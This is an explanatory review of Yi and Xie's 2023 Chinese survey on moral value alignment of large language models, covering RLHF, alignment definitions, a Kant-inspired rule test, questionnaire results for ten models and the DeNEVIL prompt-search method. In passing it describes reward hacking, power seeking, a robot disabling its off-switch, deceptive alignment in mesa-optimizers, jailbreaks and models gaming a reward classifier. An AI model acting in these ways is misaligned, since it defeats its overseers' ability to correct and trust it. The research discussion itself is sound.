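# "Unpacking the Ethical Value Alignment in Big Models": Microsoft Research Asia's 2023 Chinese-language survey

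## The paper and the ideas it explained

*Unpacking the Ethical Value Alignment in Big Models* (大模型道德价值观对齐问题剖析) is a 2023 survey in Chinese about making large AI models conform to human moral values. Xiaoyuan Yi and Xing Xie of Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing published it in the *Journal of Computer Research and Development* (计算机研究与发展), volume 60, issue 9, pages 1926 to 1945. They review the risks of such models, ethics guidelines from governments and institutions, and the methods developers use to steer model behaviour. They also test ten models with a moral questionnaire and propose a framework called equilibrium alignment (平衡对齐).

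According to the printed article, Yi and Xie's paper was received on 3 July 2023 and revised on 16 August. The journal's web page puts both dates a day earlier. The text went online on 20 August and appeared in the September issue. According to the contribution statement, Yi surveyed the literature, ran the moral tests, devised part of the theory and wrote the paper, while Xie supplied ideas for its writing and organisation, guided the design of the theory and methods, and revised the text. Jing Yao and Xiting Wang joined the two as authors of the English version. Yi, Yao and colleagues (2023) describe that version, *Unpacking the Ethical Value Alignment in Big Models*, as a modified version of the Chinese paper.

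### Big models and their risks in 2023

Yi and Xie wrote the survey in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. They drew much of their framing from *Personalisation within bounds* by Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), which noted that ChatGPT had passed 100 million users within two months.

Yi and Xie use "big model" (大模型), also known as "foundation model", to mean a model with roughly ten billion or more parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) that developers pretrain on very large data and then adapt to many tasks. Their examples include GPT-4, Google's PaLM and Meta's LLaMA. The performance of such models had kept improving as model size, data and computation grew, a pattern called a scaling law (尺度定律). The models had also shown emergent abilities (能力涌现), skills that appear or improve sharply once a model passes a certain size and are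 hard to predict from smaller models.

Some risks also depend on model size. Emergent risks (风险涌现) are problems that small models do not have, or that become drastically worse in large ones. Inverse scaling (反尺度) is the tendency of some problems to worsen as models grow. Yi and Xie cite other people's work for both and give no worked example of either. They later report findings that other problems, such as factual errors, decrease with model size, so inverse scaling is at most a claim about particular risks.

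Yi and Xie sort the harms of 2023's models into five classes. Biased and toxic language (偏激与毒性语言) comes from prejudice and abuse in human-written training text. Privacy and intellectual property problems (隐私知识产权问题) arise because a model can memorise and reproduce addresses, chat logs, articles or code. Misinformation (误导信息风险) includes answers that have gone out of date, such as who is Prime Minister of the United Kingdom. Malicious uses (恶意用途) are cases where people deliberately get models to produce such content for fraud, propaganda or incitement. Resource disparity (资源不均) covers less direct harms: some groups cannot get access to the models, some workers lose jobs or pay, and the models' owners can drown out everybody else online. Yi and Xie pair these harms with the moral ideas they violate (bias with justice, misinformation with truthfulness, toxic language with the ethics of care),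 but do not argue for the pairings.

### Alignment, proxy goals and RLHF

Yi and Xie define alignment (对齐) as controlling AI models and systems so that they conform to human intentions, goals, preferences and ethical principles. They trace the problem to *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) by Norbert Wiener, a pioneer of cybernetics. Wiener warned that people should be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want, and not a showy imitation of it. Checkers programs of the time could learn to beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play, and he worried that people might understand what a fast machine was doing only when it was too late to switch it off. He imagined a bottle factory, programmed for maximum productivity, that bankrupts its owner by making bottles he can't sell. He also told the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose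 enchanted broom nearly drowns him, which Yi and Xie also use in their introduction.

Yi and Xie would call maximum productivity a proxy goal (代理目标). Designers can seldom write down everything they care about in a form that a computer can optimise, so they substitute something easier to specify. For example, a robot rewarded for cleaning a room may earn its reward by throwing everything out if its designers have defined "clean" badly. Yi and Xie connect proxy goals with reward hacking (奖励攻击), where a system exploits flaws in its reward, and with power seeking. The Chinese text prints "power seeking" as 权利追寻, using the word for "rights" where it must mean the homophone 权力, "power".

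They give value alignment (价值观对齐) a formula as well. Take a model M, an input x, the model's output y, and a list of values v₁, v₂ and so on, such as harmlessness and fairness. The degree of alignment is then

f(M) = E_x E_y [ Σᵢ P(vᵢ | y) ]

The formula adds up the probabilities that an output satisfies each value, then averages the sum over inputs and outputs. Even human writing would not reach the maximum, so Yi and Xie add a less strict test that compares y with a human-written output y*. They count the model as sufficiently aligned when the average of Σᵢ |P(vᵢ | y*) − P(vᵢ | y)| is below some small number ε.

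Both formulas assume a judge that can tell how well a text satisfies a value, which is itself a hard problem. The first also lets a high score for fairness offset a low score for harmlessness. The second uses an absolute difference, so a model that did better than the human author would count as just as misaligned as one that did worse by the same margin. Yi and Xie do not discuss this.

Yi and Xie divide the methods for closing the gap into two families. Plug-in alignment (插入式对齐) changes few or none of the model's parameters. Developers may train a small add-on, adjust the output as the model produces it, or write the desired values into the prompt. The add-ons lose their effect as models grow, adjusting the output can damage performance on other tasks, and prompting works only with a model that already follows instructions well. Fine-tuning (微调式对齐) is more expensive because it retrains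 the model itself, but Yi and Xie judge it more effective.

In supervised fine-tuning (全监督微调, SFT), developers collect pairs of inputs and good outputs and adjust the model until it tends to answer in the same way. Early work addressed single risks, for instance by training on carefully selected non-toxic text. Later datasets covered instructions and preferences in general. The method is simple and stable, but it generalises poorly to requests unlike those in the examples, and it gives the model little information about what a bad answer looks like.

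Reinforcement learning from human feedback (基于人类反馈的强化学习, RLHF) was meant to repair both faults. Yi and Xie describe the version that Long Ouyang and colleagues published in 2022, which has three stages:

1. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and developers fine-tune the model on them. This is supervised fine-tuning.
2. Developers collect answers of varying quality, and people rank them. From the rankings the developers train a second model, the reward model (评分模型), which gives each answer a score. Training works on pairs: it pushes the score of the better answer above the score of the worse one.
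3. The original model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with a numerical reward, shifts the model towards answers with high scores. A penalty, weighted by a constant β, grows as the model drifts away from its stage-one version. Another term, weighted by γ, keeps it good at predicting ordinary text.

The reward model can score answers to prompts for which nobody wrote an example, and it penalises bad answers as well as rewarding good ones. But Yi and Xie note that developers need a great deal of computation and careful human labelling, and that the training is unstable. They also write that mainstream models had abandoned SFT for reinforcement learning, which is too strong, since SFT is the first stage of the method they go on to describe.

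*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) had pointed out that an objective learned from human feedback can still be the wrong one. The reward model is also a proxy goal, so optimising it produces whatever it happens to reward.

### Which goal, which alignment, whose principles

Yi and Xie complain that recent work uses the word "alignment" for following instructions, satisfying preferences and obeying moral principles alike. They ask readers three questions, which they credit to Kirk and colleagues.

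One question is what to align a model with (对齐的目标是什么). The options come from Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), a philosophical paper from DeepMind in which he considers six targets and finds problems with each.

| Target in Gabriel | Term in Yi and Xie | Gabriel's difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions: what I tell the system to do | 指令遵循 | Literal obedience gave King Midas what he asked for, not what he wanted |
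| Expressed intentions: what I mean it to do | 意图理解 | I may be misinformed, or mean harm |
| Revealed preferences: what my behaviour shows I prefer | 偏好满足 | Behaviour also reflects addiction, malice, or hopes that hardship has lowered |
| Informed preferences: what I would want if rational and informed | 目标实现 | Reason and full information are compatible with wanting to hurt people |
| Interest or well-being: what is objectively best for me | 福祉提升 | Stealing may be in my interest |
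| Values: what the system morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it | 道德符合 | Somebody has to choose the values |

The Chinese list keeps Gabriel's order but drops the objections that explain the move from one target to the next. It also replaces his informed preferences with "goal achievement", in which the AI completes the goals that the user desires. This omits the condition that the user be rational and informed, which was the point of Gabriel's option. Yi and Xie choose moral values as their target. Gabriel broadly does too, because he thinks that moral principles can leave people free to direct an AI while limiting what they may direct it to do.

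Yi and Xie next ask what alignment means (对齐的含义是什么) and borrow four definitions from Kenton and colleagues. One is behaviour alignment (行为对齐), which requires a system to act as a human wants. Another is intent alignment, which requires the system to try to do what the human wants, even if it sometimes fails through incompetence. Yi and Xie place RLHF partly under intent alignment.

The survey illustrates incentive alignment (激励对齐) with a cleaning robot that empties the room, but the example does not quite fit. Kenton and colleagues were concerned with secondary objectives, which a system acquires in pursuit of its main one. For example, a robot with a good definition of "clean" might still disable its off-switch, because it cannot clean while switched off. The robot that empties the room has a badly specified main objective, which Kenton and colleagues treat as a separate problem.

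Yi and Xie depart further from their source on inner alignment (内在对齐). They contrast a model's base objective (基础目标), such as accuracy in classifying texts, with its mesa-objective (台面目标), which they explain as shortcut features the model has learned. They write that none of the other kinds of alignment can be achieved when the two objectives differ.

The terms come from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), in which Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues used them more narrowly. For them, a model has a mesa-objective only if it is itself an optimiser, meaning that it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. They call such a model a mesa-optimizer and say that image classifiers generally do not search in this way. A text classifier that relies on a telltale word would normally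 have a shortcut but no mesa-objective.

The two ideas are easy to confuse because the toy example in Hubinger and colleagues involves something like a shortcut. An agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, it may head for the red objects instead. Hubinger and colleagues worry that such an agent would still navigate competently, but towards the wrong thing. The Chinese gloss omits their most serious case, deceptive alignment, in which a model pursues the training objective merely as a means to some other end. Hubinger and colleagues also allow that developers might avoid the inner alignment problem by preventing mesa-optimizers from arising. *Large Language Model Alignment*, another survey from September 2023, keeps the original definition. The Chinese translation of "mesa" also changes its meaning. 台面 means "tabletop",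 like the Spanish *mesa*, but Hubinger and colleagues took the prefix from the Greek for "below".

The remaining question is what the value principles are (对齐的准则是什么). Kirk and colleagues had asked more pointedly who the models align to. Developers usually relied on fewer than 100 paid annotators, most of them in the United States. Kirk and colleagues cite one dataset in which five contractors produced half of the data and another in which about 20 workers produced 80 percent. They call this the "tyranny of the crowdworker", which Yi and Xie render as 众包的专制. The people who rank the answers and the people who write the ranking instructions both matter here.

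The two papers propose different remedies. Kirk and colleagues suspect that fully aligning one model with all of humanity may be futile, and propose letting users shape their own models within limits set by states and companies. Yi and Xie want a single framework of universal moral values, with better intent alignment now and incentive alignment as the next step. They invite academics, companies, policymakers and regulators to write the framework. The original complaint was that the general public had been left out, but Yi and Xie include the public only by requiring that most people agree to a principle before it can bind AI.

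## Choosing the values: ethics guidelines, a rule adapted from Kant, and a test of ten models

A universal framework needs a set of values, and by 2023 governments and institutions had already proposed many. Yi and Xie count more than 80 AI ethics guidelines from countries including China, the United States, Germany and Japan, and summarise seven. They think having so many guidelines has confused developers more than it has guided them.

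"Unpacking the Ethical Value Alignment in Big Models" criticizes most of the guidelines for mixing ethical values (道德价值), such as fairness, justice and doing no harm, with applied principles (应用准则), such as transparency, security and human control. For example, the *Ethical Norms for New Generation AI*, written by a Chinese committee in 2021, lists fairness and justice alongside privacy, security and controllability.

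Governments and non-profits tend to write vague guidelines. In its recommendation on the ethics of AI, UNESCO calls for respect for human rights, fundamental freedoms and human dignity, principles that few people oppose but that give engineers little practical guidance. AI researchers and companies tend to write narrow guidelines that cover privacy, explainability and robustness but neglect care, justice and freedom. Guidelines also conflict with one another. For example, transparency conflicts with security because a fully transparent system is easier to attack.

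Some of this criticism is unfair. Yi and Xie list only the "values" in UNESCO's document and the "basic norms" in China's, where one would expect general language. They also distinguish values from principles inconsistently, using fairness as an example of both a high-level value and a technical problem that researchers have largely worked out. And they understate how much the guidelines agree. Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls had reduced the guidelines to five principles, and four of those (beneficence, doing no harm, autonomy and justice) also appear in a longer list by Anna Jobin and colleagues. The complaint about conflict between principles is stronger, but tidier lists would not remove the conflict, because transparency and security would still clash in any framework that kept both.

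### The AI categorical imperative

To decide which candidates should bind AI, Yi and Xie turn to deontology, the school of ethics that judges an act by whether it follows the right rules. They like it because its rules are rational, widely acceptable and easy to learn. Their model is Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, which tells people to act only on principles that they could at the same time will to be universal laws. They replace people with AI as the subject and call the result the AI categorical imperative. It has two formulations:

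- F1: AI acts only on principles that humans can at the same time will to be universal laws for AI.
- F2: AI must treat humans as ends, and not as means. For example, user A may not have an AI harm or control user B.

F1 has three properties. Universality (A1) means that once a principle becomes a rule, every AI system must follow it. Absolute necessity (A2) means that AI must follow it in all circumstances. Consensus (A3) means that a principle can become a rule only if most people agree to it. Kant's test does not require this agreement. Yi and Xie use A3 to replace his idea that rational beings make moral laws for themselves, because they regard AI as a tool and want its rules to express human autonomy.

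They then ask two questions about each candidate. Would adopting it, or failing to adopt it, lead to catastrophic collapse (S1), in which AI becomes unusable or society suffers a legal, political or economic disaster? And would it violate the will of most people (S2)? For a candidate c, models M₁, M₂ and so on, and tasks a₁, a₂ and so on, they define a score:

π(c) = Σᵢ Σⱼ P(S1 | F1, F2, aⱼ; Mᵢ) × P(S2 | F1, F2, aⱼ; Mᵢ)

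Ideally, a candidate becomes a rule only if π(c) is zero. Since models are probabilistic and alignment is imperfect, Yi and Xie accept any score below a small number ε. They suggest estimating S1 by simulating societies of AI agents, and S2 by simulation or by red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. They concede that estimating both accurately and efficiently remains hard.

The score is less Kantian than its name suggests. Yi and Xie adapt S1 from Kant's "contradiction in conception", which is a logical failure. If everybody made false promises, for example, nobody would believe promises, so making one would be pointless. S1 is instead a prediction of disastrous results. That is closer to rule utilitarianism, which favours the rules that would have the best results if everybody followed them.

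The survey's main example is truthfulness. If AI were allowed to lie, all models would produce some false content, even honest ones, because they might process or train on another model's output. Users, who cannot check the content, would then stop trusting and using the models. Truthfulness should therefore be a rule. More generally, the higher the score of a rule's opposite, π(¬c), the more urgently AI needs the rule.

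This argument covers S1 but not S2, although the formula needs both. It also counts factual errors and hallucinations (made-up content) as lies, but a ban on lying would not stop a model from making mistakes. The harm of allowing lies also doesn't show that an absolute duty of truthfulness would pass the test, since people want models to write fiction and keep secrets. The prediction has not held up well so far. Models still make things up, yet *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (Andersen and Dichas, 2026) cites an estimate that generative AI reached 53 percent of the population within three years.

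The formula has a more basic problem. It multiplies the probability that a rule causes a collapse by the probability that it violates most people's will, which gives the probability that both happen, but for Kant either contradiction is enough to reject a principle. Suppose that, for one model and one task, the two probabilities are 0.001 and 0.9. The product is 0.0009, so the rule passes if ε is 0.001, even though most people would probably reject it. If we swap the two numbers, a rule with a 90 percent chance of causing a catastrophe passes too. In both cases, the probability of at least one bad outcome is 1 − (0.999 × 0.1), or 0.9001.

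Multiplying also assumes that S1 and S2 are independent, as Yi and Xie acknowledge. But people generally don't want catastrophes, so the two should tend to occur together. If each had a probability of 0.01 and they always coincided, the probability of both would be 0.01, a hundred times the product.

The sum is also a problem because it grows with the number of models and tasks. Over ten models and a hundred tasks, 0.0009 per pair adds up to 0.9, so the rule that passed before now fails. Taking an average would fix this, and using the probability of at least one bad outcome would fix the earlier problem.

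Neither repair helps with A2. If transparency and security both become rules, AI must follow both in every situation. But because π(c) scores one rule at a time, it doesn't show which should take priority when they clash. Yi and Xie criticise Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics for their rigidity, but Asimov did rank his laws by priority.

They also write that moral values vary with time, culture and situation, and that developers cannot simply build one fixed moral framework into a model. For example, they say ideas of racial and gender equality did not exist in feudal times. Under A3, a feudal majority could have kept equality out of the rules. A few very general principles might survive such changes, but they would probably be as vague as the guidelines.

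Yi and Xie answer three objections to deontology by arguing that it suits AI better than people. People have wills of their own and will not all follow a rule every time, but training can make a model follow one with high probability. Deontology neglects emotion, but this matters less for a tool. It also judges people by motives that nobody can observe, whereas models can partly explain their decisions and researchers can study the models' internal parts.

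High probability is not absolute necessity, and Yi and Xie themselves cite a theoretical proof that RLHF cannot completely remove harmful behaviour. Their point about motives depends partly on whether models describe themselves accurately, and later evidence on that is discouraging. They also don't address conflicts between duties, the most important objection here.

### Ten models and a moral questionnaire

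Since most of the guidelines predate big models, Yi and Xie also wanted to know what values the models already showed. They considered Schwartz's theory of basic values, a psychological account of what motivates people across cultures, but judged that only five of its values concern morality, so they chose moral foundations theory instead. Jonathan Haidt, Craig Joseph, Jesse Graham and other psychologists developed it to explain why moral judgements differ between people and cultures. It sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (also called purity).

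The theory has its own survey, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. The standard version has 30 questions, six for each foundation. In half of them, respondents rate how relevant a consideration is to deciding right and wrong, such as whether some people were treated differently from others. In the other half, they rate how far they agree with a moral statement.

Yi and Xie put the questionnaire to ten models:

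- Meta's LLaMA-30B and LLaMA-65B, which had only been through pretraining
- Vicuna-13B and StableLM-13B, which they describe as built on LLaMA-13B
- the Chinese models GLM-130B, ChatGLM-6B and SparkDesk
- ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's Bard

The researchers asked each question three times and averaged the answers. When a closed model refused to answer, they recorded a fairly neutral answer. When an open model refused, they used the option the model gave the highest probability. They do not report how often models refused. Recording a neutral answer pulls a closed model's score towards the middle, while using the most probable option can record a strong opinion for an open model. The standard scale has six points, so it has no exact middle.

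They draw four conclusions:

1. Moral alignment tends to improve as models in the same family get bigger and more capable. LLaMA-65B scored higher than LLaMA-30B on four of the five foundations. GLM-130B did badly for its size, and they guess that it was too poor at following instructions and kept giving the same answer.
2. Models that had been through supervised fine-tuning or RLHF generally scored higher than those that had not. ChatGLM-6B beat the much larger GLM-130B.
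3. Newer aligned models favoured care and fairness, with surprisingly high scores for Bard and GPT-4. On loyalty, authority and sanctity they scored below even the unaligned LLaMA. Yi and Xie's explanation is that developers were already working on toxicity and bias, which correspond to care and fairness, while the other three foundations vary more between societies.
4. Once a model is capable enough, the alignment method matters most. ChatGPT and Bard had similar scores, and Vicuna did better than StableLM.

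Yi and Xie warn that the questionnaire is short, that the answers are partly random and that the results may not be robust. They also call the test too simple for a deep analysis of a model's values.

The first two conclusions treat a high score as a good score, but the questionnaire has no right answers. It measures how much weight a respondent gives each concern, so scoring highly on authority doesn't make somebody more moral. The third conclusion also undercuts the second, because the newer aligned models scored below an unaligned one on three of the five foundations. As for the fourth, the chart lists 175 billion parameters for ChatGPT and 340 billion for Bard, but Yi and Xie give no source for either number.

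Their chart also has no human baseline, so it cannot support their statement that the models are not fully aligned with human moral foundations. Published human results help here. Iyer, Koleva and colleagues (2012), in *Understanding Libertarian Morality*, collected answers from 64,109 liberals, 13,537 conservatives and 8,539 libertarians. All were raised in the United States, and all had chosen to visit a research website, so they are not a representative sample. The average scores, from 0 to 5, were:

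| Foundation | Liberals | Conservatives | Libertarians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 3.68 | 3.03 | 2.73 |
| Fairness | 3.76 | 3.02 | 3.09 |
| Loyalty | 2.14 | 3.12 | 2.25 |
| Authority | 2.12 | 3.32 | 2.16 |
| Sanctity | 1.37 | 3.00 | 1.35 |

The newer models' profiles roughly resemble that of liberals. Libertarians also put care and fairness first, but they score lower on both than liberals do, and Bard and GPT-4 scored notably high. The pattern is not purely political, though, since the 1,282 Norwegians in a sample used by Andersen and Dichas also put care and fairness above the other three on average. Their gap was about 0.9 points per question, compared with 1.8 for the American liberals and about 1.8 for Google's Gemma 4, one of the models Andersen and Dichas tested. Gemma 4's profile, at least, looks like an exaggerated version of a common human one.

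Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern using another method. He had 21 models from six developers rate how wrong the behaviour was in 116 short scenes, and compared their ratings with those of a US sample. On average, the models judged violations of care and fairness more harshly than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less harshly, with the biggest gap on loyalty. Kirgis suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers train for directly, but he did not test this.

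So Yi and Xie's third conclusion has held up quite well, but their first has not. Kirgis found that, for almost all developers, larger and more capable models were further from the human baseline. *Cross-Cultural Value Alignment Frameworks for Responsible AI Governance* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 20 Chinese and Western models and also reports that alignment with human survey answers does not rise steadily with size.

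Models do not always tilt towards care and fairness either. *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023) found that the default profile of an older GPT-3 model was closest to that of human conservatives. When told to answer as a conservative, the model became less like real conservatives, because it gave fairness too little weight. People make the same mistake. In *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* (2012), Graham, Nosek and Haidt asked Americans to answer as a typical conservative would. They rated the relevance of fairness at 2.29 on average, while actual conservatives rated it at 3.11. The model may have learned the stereotype from what people write about conservatives.

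### Do the scores mean anything?

All these comparisons assume that a questionnaire designed for people measures something real in a language model. The best evidence for this comes from *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, in which Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models the moral questionnaire and tests of sexism and racism. Most models answered reworded questions about as consistently as people do. Some scores were also related as psychologists would expect. For example, models that scored higher on authority tended to score higher on benevolent sexism, the belief that women are pure and need men's protection.

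But many models changed their answers when Jung and colleagues listed the options in reverse order, which should make no difference. Andersen and Dichas saw the same problem. Reversing the scale roughly halved Gemma 4's measured distance from the average Norwegian, from 5.42 to 2.80, and they could not tell which number was more accurate.

They also used the questionnaire's two attention checks, which catch people who answer without reading, and three of their six models failed. These gave flat or middling answers that looked close to human on average but did not track the content of the questions. Yi and Xie suspected much the same of GLM-130B but report no such check.

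Language and role-play also affect the results. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a political questionnaire in several languages. Rewording it barely changed individual answers (the correlations were above 0.9), but eliminated a 2.125-point difference between GPT-3.5's economic scores in two languages. Yi and Xie do not say which language they used for their Chinese and Western models. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) found that assigning personas substantially changed the models' moral profiles. One persona raised the scores for authority and sanctity, and another lowered the scores for most of the foundations.

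Even a stable score may reflect something other than the trait it is named after. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on personality, values, emotions and other subjects. A single response tendency accounted for 47.1 percent of the variation in the scores. It reflected both how readily a model claims to have inner experiences and how readily it gives socially desirable answers. High scores on care and fairness might therefore partly reflect a general tendency to give such answers, though Plisiecki and colleagues did not test that directly.

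The questionnaire also has problems when people take it. Yi and Xie describe theories like this one as supplying the "basis vectors" of ethical norms, a small set of directions from which the rest can be built. But *Remapping the foundations of morality* confirmed that existing models of how the answers group together fit human data poorly. In the Norwegian sample, loyalty, authority and sanctity were also strongly correlated, at 0.64 to 0.67, so they are hardly separate directions. Psychologists have since revised the questionnaire and split fairness into equality and proportionality. *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* groups equality with care but proportionality with loyalty, authority and purity. A high fairness score on the old version does not show whether a model favours equality or proportionality.

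The most damaging evidence comes from Jung and colleagues, who asked models for advice on realistic dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's poor work to a manager. They then had GPT-4o judge which moral foundations the advice supported. The questionnaire scores correlated weakly or negatively with the advice. On sexism and racism, models with better test scores tended to behave worse.

Other ways of asking models about themselves do little better. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.04 between what models said they would do and what they did, where zero means no relationship. Asking them to choose between two situations raised it to 0.22. A questionnaire written specially for language models does not solve the problem either. In one comparison in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), the models'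 scores correlated at 0.18 with human ratings of their behaviour.

Yi and Xie's test is therefore better evidence of how ten models answered a survey in 2023 than of the values they would act on. Jung and colleagues recommend keeping the psychological theory but testing models on tasks close to real use. They cite DeNEVIL, a method that Yi, Xie and others published later in 2023, as an early step in that direction.

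## Equilibrium alignment and the work that followed

Yi and Xie took their questionnaire results as a sign that models needed further alignment. They reviewed the available methods, listed the obstacles and proposed equilibrium alignment.

### Methods and obstacles in 2023

In 2023, developers had five kinds of alignment method, three in the plug-in family and two in the fine-tuning family. Among the plug-in methods, parameter-efficient tuning (参数高效的调整) trains a small part of the model or a small add-on, such as a filter that removes gender information from the output of Google's BERT model. Output rectification (输出矫正) changes the probabilities of the model's next words. One version uses P(x | c, a) ∝ P(a | x, c) P(x | c), where c is the prompt, x is a possible text and a is an attribute such as being non-toxic. A text therefore becomes more likely if a classifier rates it as non-toxic. In-context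 learning (上下文学习) puts the desired values in the prompt, or asks the model to criticise and revise its own answer. The fine-tuning methods are supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. Researchers had also begun to replace some of the human labour in fine-tuning. Constitutional AI, for example, uses the model's own critiques and revisions to produce training data.

Yi and Xie listed seven obstacles as of 2023. Values vary with time, culture and situation. Alignment was only partly effective, and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) still worked. Alignment was also expensive, typically requiring tens of thousands of human-labelled examples, and data on moral questions was scarce. Evaluations covered a few risks, such as toxicity and bias, rather than moral values in general. Developers struggled to explain why an answer followed or broke a principle. Alignment could make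 a model worse at other tasks, an effect known as the alignment tax (对齐税), though some studies had found little or no loss, or even an improvement. Finally, people would find it hard to supervise models that outperformed them, the problem of scalable oversight (可扩展性监管).

### Measuring the gap

Yi and Xie measure alignment by the average gap between a value classifier's scores for human answers (y*) and model answers (y), summed over all values. A model counts as aligned if the gap is below ε. For example, if fairness is the only value, ε is 0.1 and human answers score 0.6, a model whose answers score 0.9 has a gap of 0.3 and counts as misaligned. A model that scores 0.3 has the same gap. A model therefore gets a perfect result only if it is as unfair as people are, which is an odd target because Yi and Xie attribute much of the models' bias to human writing. Counting only shortfalls, with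 max(0, P(vᵢ | y*) − P(vᵢ | y)), would avoid penalizing models that are fairer than people. The gap would then be 0 for the model that scores 0.9 and 0.3 for the model that scores 0.3.

### What equilibrium alignment proposes

Equilibrium alignment is named for three balances: among the aligned model's abilities, among the classifier's properties, and between fixed principles and learned values. In the English version, Yi, Xie and their co-authors credit a discussion by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, who had trained the model Delphi to make moral judgements.

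An aligned model should have four capabilities:

- **Comprehension (道德理解能力):** it understands moral concepts such as fairness and respect, and can tell whether an action violates them.
- **Diagnosis (道德诊断能力):** it notices moral problems in a particular situation, including problems in its own output, and compares possible solutions.
- **Rectification (道德矫正能力):** it corrects its mistakes. Models could already do this to some extent when users asked them to, but Yi and Xie want them to do it unprompted.
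- **Performance (性能维持能力):** it remains good at its ordinary tasks.

Comprehension was still weak in some models. Yi and Xie cite a finding that GPT-3, without further training, got only 60.2 percent of simple moral judgements right. A far smaller fine-tuned model, with 770 million parameters, did much better.

The classifier that supplies P(vᵢ | y) needs four properties. Generality (泛化性) means it can judge any text against any statement of a value. Timeliness (时效性) means it can handle new content and new values without extensive retraining. A classifier trained only on fairness examples, for instance, should also be able to judge justice, and developers may adjust less than 1 percent of its parameters to do this. Pluralism (多元性) means it can judge differently for different cultures, or offer several judgements with reasons when it cannot resolve a conflict. Interpretability (可解释性) means it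 explains which principle it applied and where that principle holds.

Yi and Xie want to use this classifier both to reward the model during training and to grade the result. This is risky because the model may learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes, and the classifier would then grade the resulting outputs as aligned. Developers would need at least a second classifier or human raters to catch this. Yi and Xie also expect the classifier to help with scalable oversight, but if it judged morality better than people do, people would have trouble checking the classifier as well as the model.

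### Judging morally and acting morally

A model can identify the right answer and still not act on it. Yi and Xie quote a line from the *Book of Documents* (尚书), an ancient Chinese classic, which says that knowing is easy and acting is hard. RLHF makes the problem worse because it rewards answers that human raters like, so a model may give the "standard answer" to a moral question, then break the same principle while writing or analysing something.

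They propose testing moral judgement (道德判断) and moral action (道德行为) separately:

- Judgement: E over x ∼ p(x) of P(v | x; M)
- Action: E over x ∼ p(x; M) of P(v | x)

In the judgement test, the model M judges texts it is given, whereas in the action test M writes the texts and a separate classifier judges them.

The distinction is sound, but the judgement formula only measures how often the model classifies a text as satisfying a value, so a model that labelled every text fair would get a perfect score. To measure accuracy, the formula would need correct labels to compare with the model's judgements. Yi and Xie match the two tests to comprehension and diagnosis, and offer no comparable formula for rectification or performance.

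### Fixed principles and learned values

The last part of the framework concerns which values the model should follow. Yi and Xie combine the top-down view that people can derive moral norms by reasoning, as Kant tried to do, with the bottom-up view that norms are patterns in people's judgements about particular cases. They argue that big models now understand instructions well enough to try following abstract moral rules, which some earlier researchers had thought AI could not do.

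For the top-down part, developers choose high-priority principles v₁ to vₖ, using a test such as the AI categorical imperative, and optimise the model's answers given those principles, P(y | x, v₁, …, vₖ; M). For the bottom-up part, the model learns a further value v′ from its users:

v′ = argmax_v E_x E_y [ P_human(v | x, y) ]

v′ is the value people are most likely to see in the model's answers. Yi and Xie expect learned values to vary with culture and situation, while the fixed principles keep out the prejudice and abuse in user data. For example, an assistant might learn different manners in Tokyo and New York but refuse to insult people in either city.

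The formula averages over answers the model already gives, so it finds the value those answers express, which may not be the value users want. It would tend to select a value that nearly every answer satisfies, such as politeness. The formula also gives a single value for all prompts, unless developers calculate it separately for each community.

Yi and Xie base this pairing on the philosopher John Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium, which they correctly describe as mutual adjustment between general principles and judgements about particular cases. Someone who believes that lying is always wrong, but also feels sure that they should lie to a murderer about where his victim is hiding, might revise either belief. In equilibrium alignment, however, the fixed principles constrain what the model learns from users, but nothing in the formulas lets users' judgements change the principles.

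Yi and Xie write elsewhere that researchers should monitor deployed models and keep revising the universal framework. These revisions would supply the missing half of Rawls's idea, but people would have to make them outside the algorithm, and they give no rule for when a common judgement should overturn a principle.

Yi and Xie propose the framework but do not test it. They did not build the classifier or align a model this way.

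### DeNEVIL: testing values through stories

Microsoft lists the Chinese survey and the later papers discussed here as publications of one project, Value Compass. This shows that they belong to a common research programme, but it doesn't establish that the later papers were meant to implement equilibrium alignment. The next two papers do not cite the survey, although Yi and Xie co-wrote both.

The closest match came in October 2023, when Duan, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *DeNEVIL*, argued that moral questionnaires test what models know rather than what they do. Their score averages a classifier's judgements of the text a model generates, which is essentially the survey's moral action test. To find revealing prompts, they use a search:

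1. A capable model, such as ChatGPT, writes a scenario in which somebody violates a principle, such as "It's wrong to break your word". ChatGPT then splits it into an opening and an ending.
2. The model under test writes new endings that violate the principle, and a classifier picks out the worst.
3. The model rewrites the opening to make those endings more likely, and the process repeats.

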